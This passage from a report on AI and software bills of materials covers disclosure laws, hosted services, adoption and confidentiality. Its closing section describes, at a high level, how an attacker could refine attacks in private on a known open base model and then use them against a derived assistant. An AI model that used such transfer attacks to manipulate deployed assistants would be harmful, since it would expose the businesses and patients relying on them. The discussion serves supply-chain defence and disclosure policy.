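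When the contractor finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains that component. The contractor would therefore have to warn Alder-8B's publisher. For inherited flaws, it is more important that the publisher warn the other companies that had built on the model, but a publisher outside the Act would have no duty as a manufacturer to do so.

The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects market authorities to rely on it to interpret the rules consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). On that date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, manufacturers still had no officially listed technical standard they could follow to be presumed compliant.

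### The AI Act and rules outside Europe

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with what model developers must tell the companies that build on their models. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give those companies documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations. The documentation must at least cover the architecture, the licence and the type and origin of the training data, but it need not list known vulnerabilities. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The contractor might therefore receive documentation if it bought access to a closed model, but have no right to any for Alder-8B.

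The AI Act also imposes documentation duties on providers of high-risk systems. These duties had not taken effect as of June 2026, according to *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm notes that these duties overlap with the voluntary G7 elements, so an AI-BOM could help a provider comply.

India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has technical guidelines that cover AI-BOMs and bills of materials for software, cryptography and hardware. CISA describes the guidelines as setting out requirements, but suppliers usually have to comply with technical guidelines only when a law, regulator or contract requires it.

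Until January 2026, two memoranda required US federal agencies to obtain security attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. The Office of Management and Budget then replaced that requirement with a policy that lets each agency decide according to risk. The rules are stricter for medical devices. Since March 2023, manufacturers seeking approval for devices with cybersecurity risks have had to give an SBOM to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. None of the US rules that Morgan Lewis describes specifically requires an AI-BOM.

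| Text | Legal force | What suppliers must or should provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, with reporting since September 2026 and most other duties from December 2027 | Vulnerability reports, and an SBOM for the authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Binding, with an exemption for many open-source models | Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model |
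| US medical device law | Binding | An SBOM for the FDA |
| US federal procurement policy | Each agency decides | Possibly an SBOM or an attestation |
| CERT-In guidelines | Technical guidelines | Several kinds of bill of materials, including AI-BOMs |
| G7 minimum elements | Voluntary | An AI-BOM |
| CISA's 2026 SBOM minimum elements | Voluntary | An SBOM |
| CISA's VEX documents | Voluntary | VEX statements |

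Contracts can make voluntary guidance binding. Morgan Lewis expects the G7 elements to appear in procurement rules, security questionnaires and insurance forms, and suggests that customers with higher-risk uses consider requiring timely updates when a model or dataset changes. A contract is probably the clinic's most reliable way to get what it needs. It could require the contractor to name every base model, pass on disclosures within a few days and support each VEX statement with test results.

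### Why hosted services fit badly

An SBOM for installed software describes something the customer has. If the clinic used a hosted model instead, the provider would control the weights, the serving framework and some of the filters. The contractor would write the system prompt and connect the booking tool, and the clinic would decide which documents to index and who may approve changes. A complete AI-BOM would need contributions from all three. CISA warns that shared responsibility between the producers and operators of hosted software may rule out some uses of an SBOM.

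Hosted software also changes often, and CISA concedes that delivering an SBOM for every update could overwhelm both providers and customers. Providers could instead let customers fetch a snapshot through an API when they need one. They should also keep old snapshots, because a clinic that discovers in December that somebody manipulated its calendar in October needs to know which model was running then. Providers usually have an exact specification of the software they put on their servers, so much of the record may already exist.

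However, the customer can do less with the information. If a serving framework has a flaw like the one in PyTorch, only the provider can install the update. The clinic mainly needs to know whether it was exposed and for how long, and a dated VEX statement could show this more directly than a list of components. For a behavioural flaw, the clinic has more options, such as requiring staff approval, so it is useful for the clinic to know about the flaw even before the provider acts.

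The Cyber Resilience Act covers only some hosted software. It applies to remote processing that a product needs in order to work, if the product's manufacturer developed the remote software or took responsibility for its development. If the contractor sold a phone app that relied on the contractor's own servers, the Act would cover both. If the app called another company's model, the Act could exclude that service because someone else designed it. The Act may not cover a chatbot offered only through a website, though the EU's NIS2 directive on network security applies to medium-sized and large cloud providers.

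A contractor that rents a model still has its own duties, though. The law firm CMS thinks the choice between a commercial API and an open-source model has little effect on the legal position of a company that builds AI into its product. But renting makes those duties harder to fulfil, because the contractor can't inspect the weights or stop the provider from changing them.

### What suppliers publish in practice

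Evidence on adoption consists largely of general impressions. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) reports that adoption has been slow and that many AI-BOMs are incomplete or inaccurate. It attributes this to gaps in developers' knowledge and the complexity of AI systems, but gives no counts. Friedman, who took part in the VEX working group for CISA, says in *What's in your AI?* (2026) that most organisations have limited visibility into the models, data and services behind their AI systems, but also gives no figure.

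Neither source measures how many products have an AI-BOM or what share of the fields suppliers fill in. The closest evidence is the public information an AI-BOM would draw on, which is often incomplete for both lineage and quantisation. An AI-BOM generated automatically from that information would usually have gaps, although a supplier's private records may be more complete.

Companies issue VEX statements about AI software such as vLLM and Keras. But developers have little reason to write them about the behaviour of model weights, because OpenAI and NVIDIA are reluctant to give CVE numbers to flaws in that behaviour.

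Tool support is also uneven. DefectDojo can act on the status in a VEX statement for any component. But according to Trent, current SBOM generators and scanners struggle to find components that are model weights or prompt templates rather than packages.

### Do these documents help attackers or expose secrets?

Suppliers have two main objections to sharing this information. An attacker could use a bill of materials to find products with a known flaw, and a competitor could use it to learn how a product works. For models, a competitor could also learn about the training data and methods, and the document could embarrass the supplier by showing that an expensive product is a lightly modified free model.

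The US Commerce Department first proposed that makers of internet-connected cars and importers of certain components file bills of materials every year. It dropped the filing requirement after commenters raised concerns about the sensitivity of the information, according to Morgan Lewis. Companies must instead keep evidence that they have checked their supply chains, which may include an SBOM, and produce it on request. The European Union does not require manufacturers to make their SBOMs public either.

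The usual reply is that a supplier can share a document with customers without publishing it. CISA accepts access controls as long as they don't keep the data from authorised recipients or their security tools. A supplier that withholds details should give customers a way to ask about missing security information. The contractor could name Alder-8B to the clinic and keep its fine-tuning recipe secret. The clinic needs the model's name to act when a flaw is disclosed, but would seldom be helped by the recipe.

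Secrecy also protects less than suppliers may hope. An attacker can try a known exploit on many products without knowing what they contain, and tests such as Stemma can often identify a model's base from its answers. The clinic could run the same tests, but it would have to test every product it uses, whereas an attacker needs only one that is vulnerable.

This reply is weaker for behavioural flaws. Disclosing that a product contains an old version of OpenSSL mostly stops helping attackers once customers have upgraded, but a model's lineage stays useful to them for as long as the model is in service. An attacker who knows that the assistant descends from Alder-8B can download Alder-8B, develop attacks on it in private and then send the clinic only those that work. Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that many of these attacks would also work on the assistant.

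Under the Cyber Resilience Act, when a manufacturer reports an exploited vulnerability that has no fix or mitigation, the authorities must share the details under strict security protocols and only with those who need to know. Suppliers could handle behavioural flaws similarly. They could give every customer the base model's name, the status and the recommended safeguards, and share working attack prompts only with the publisher and with testers who have agreed to keep them confidential.
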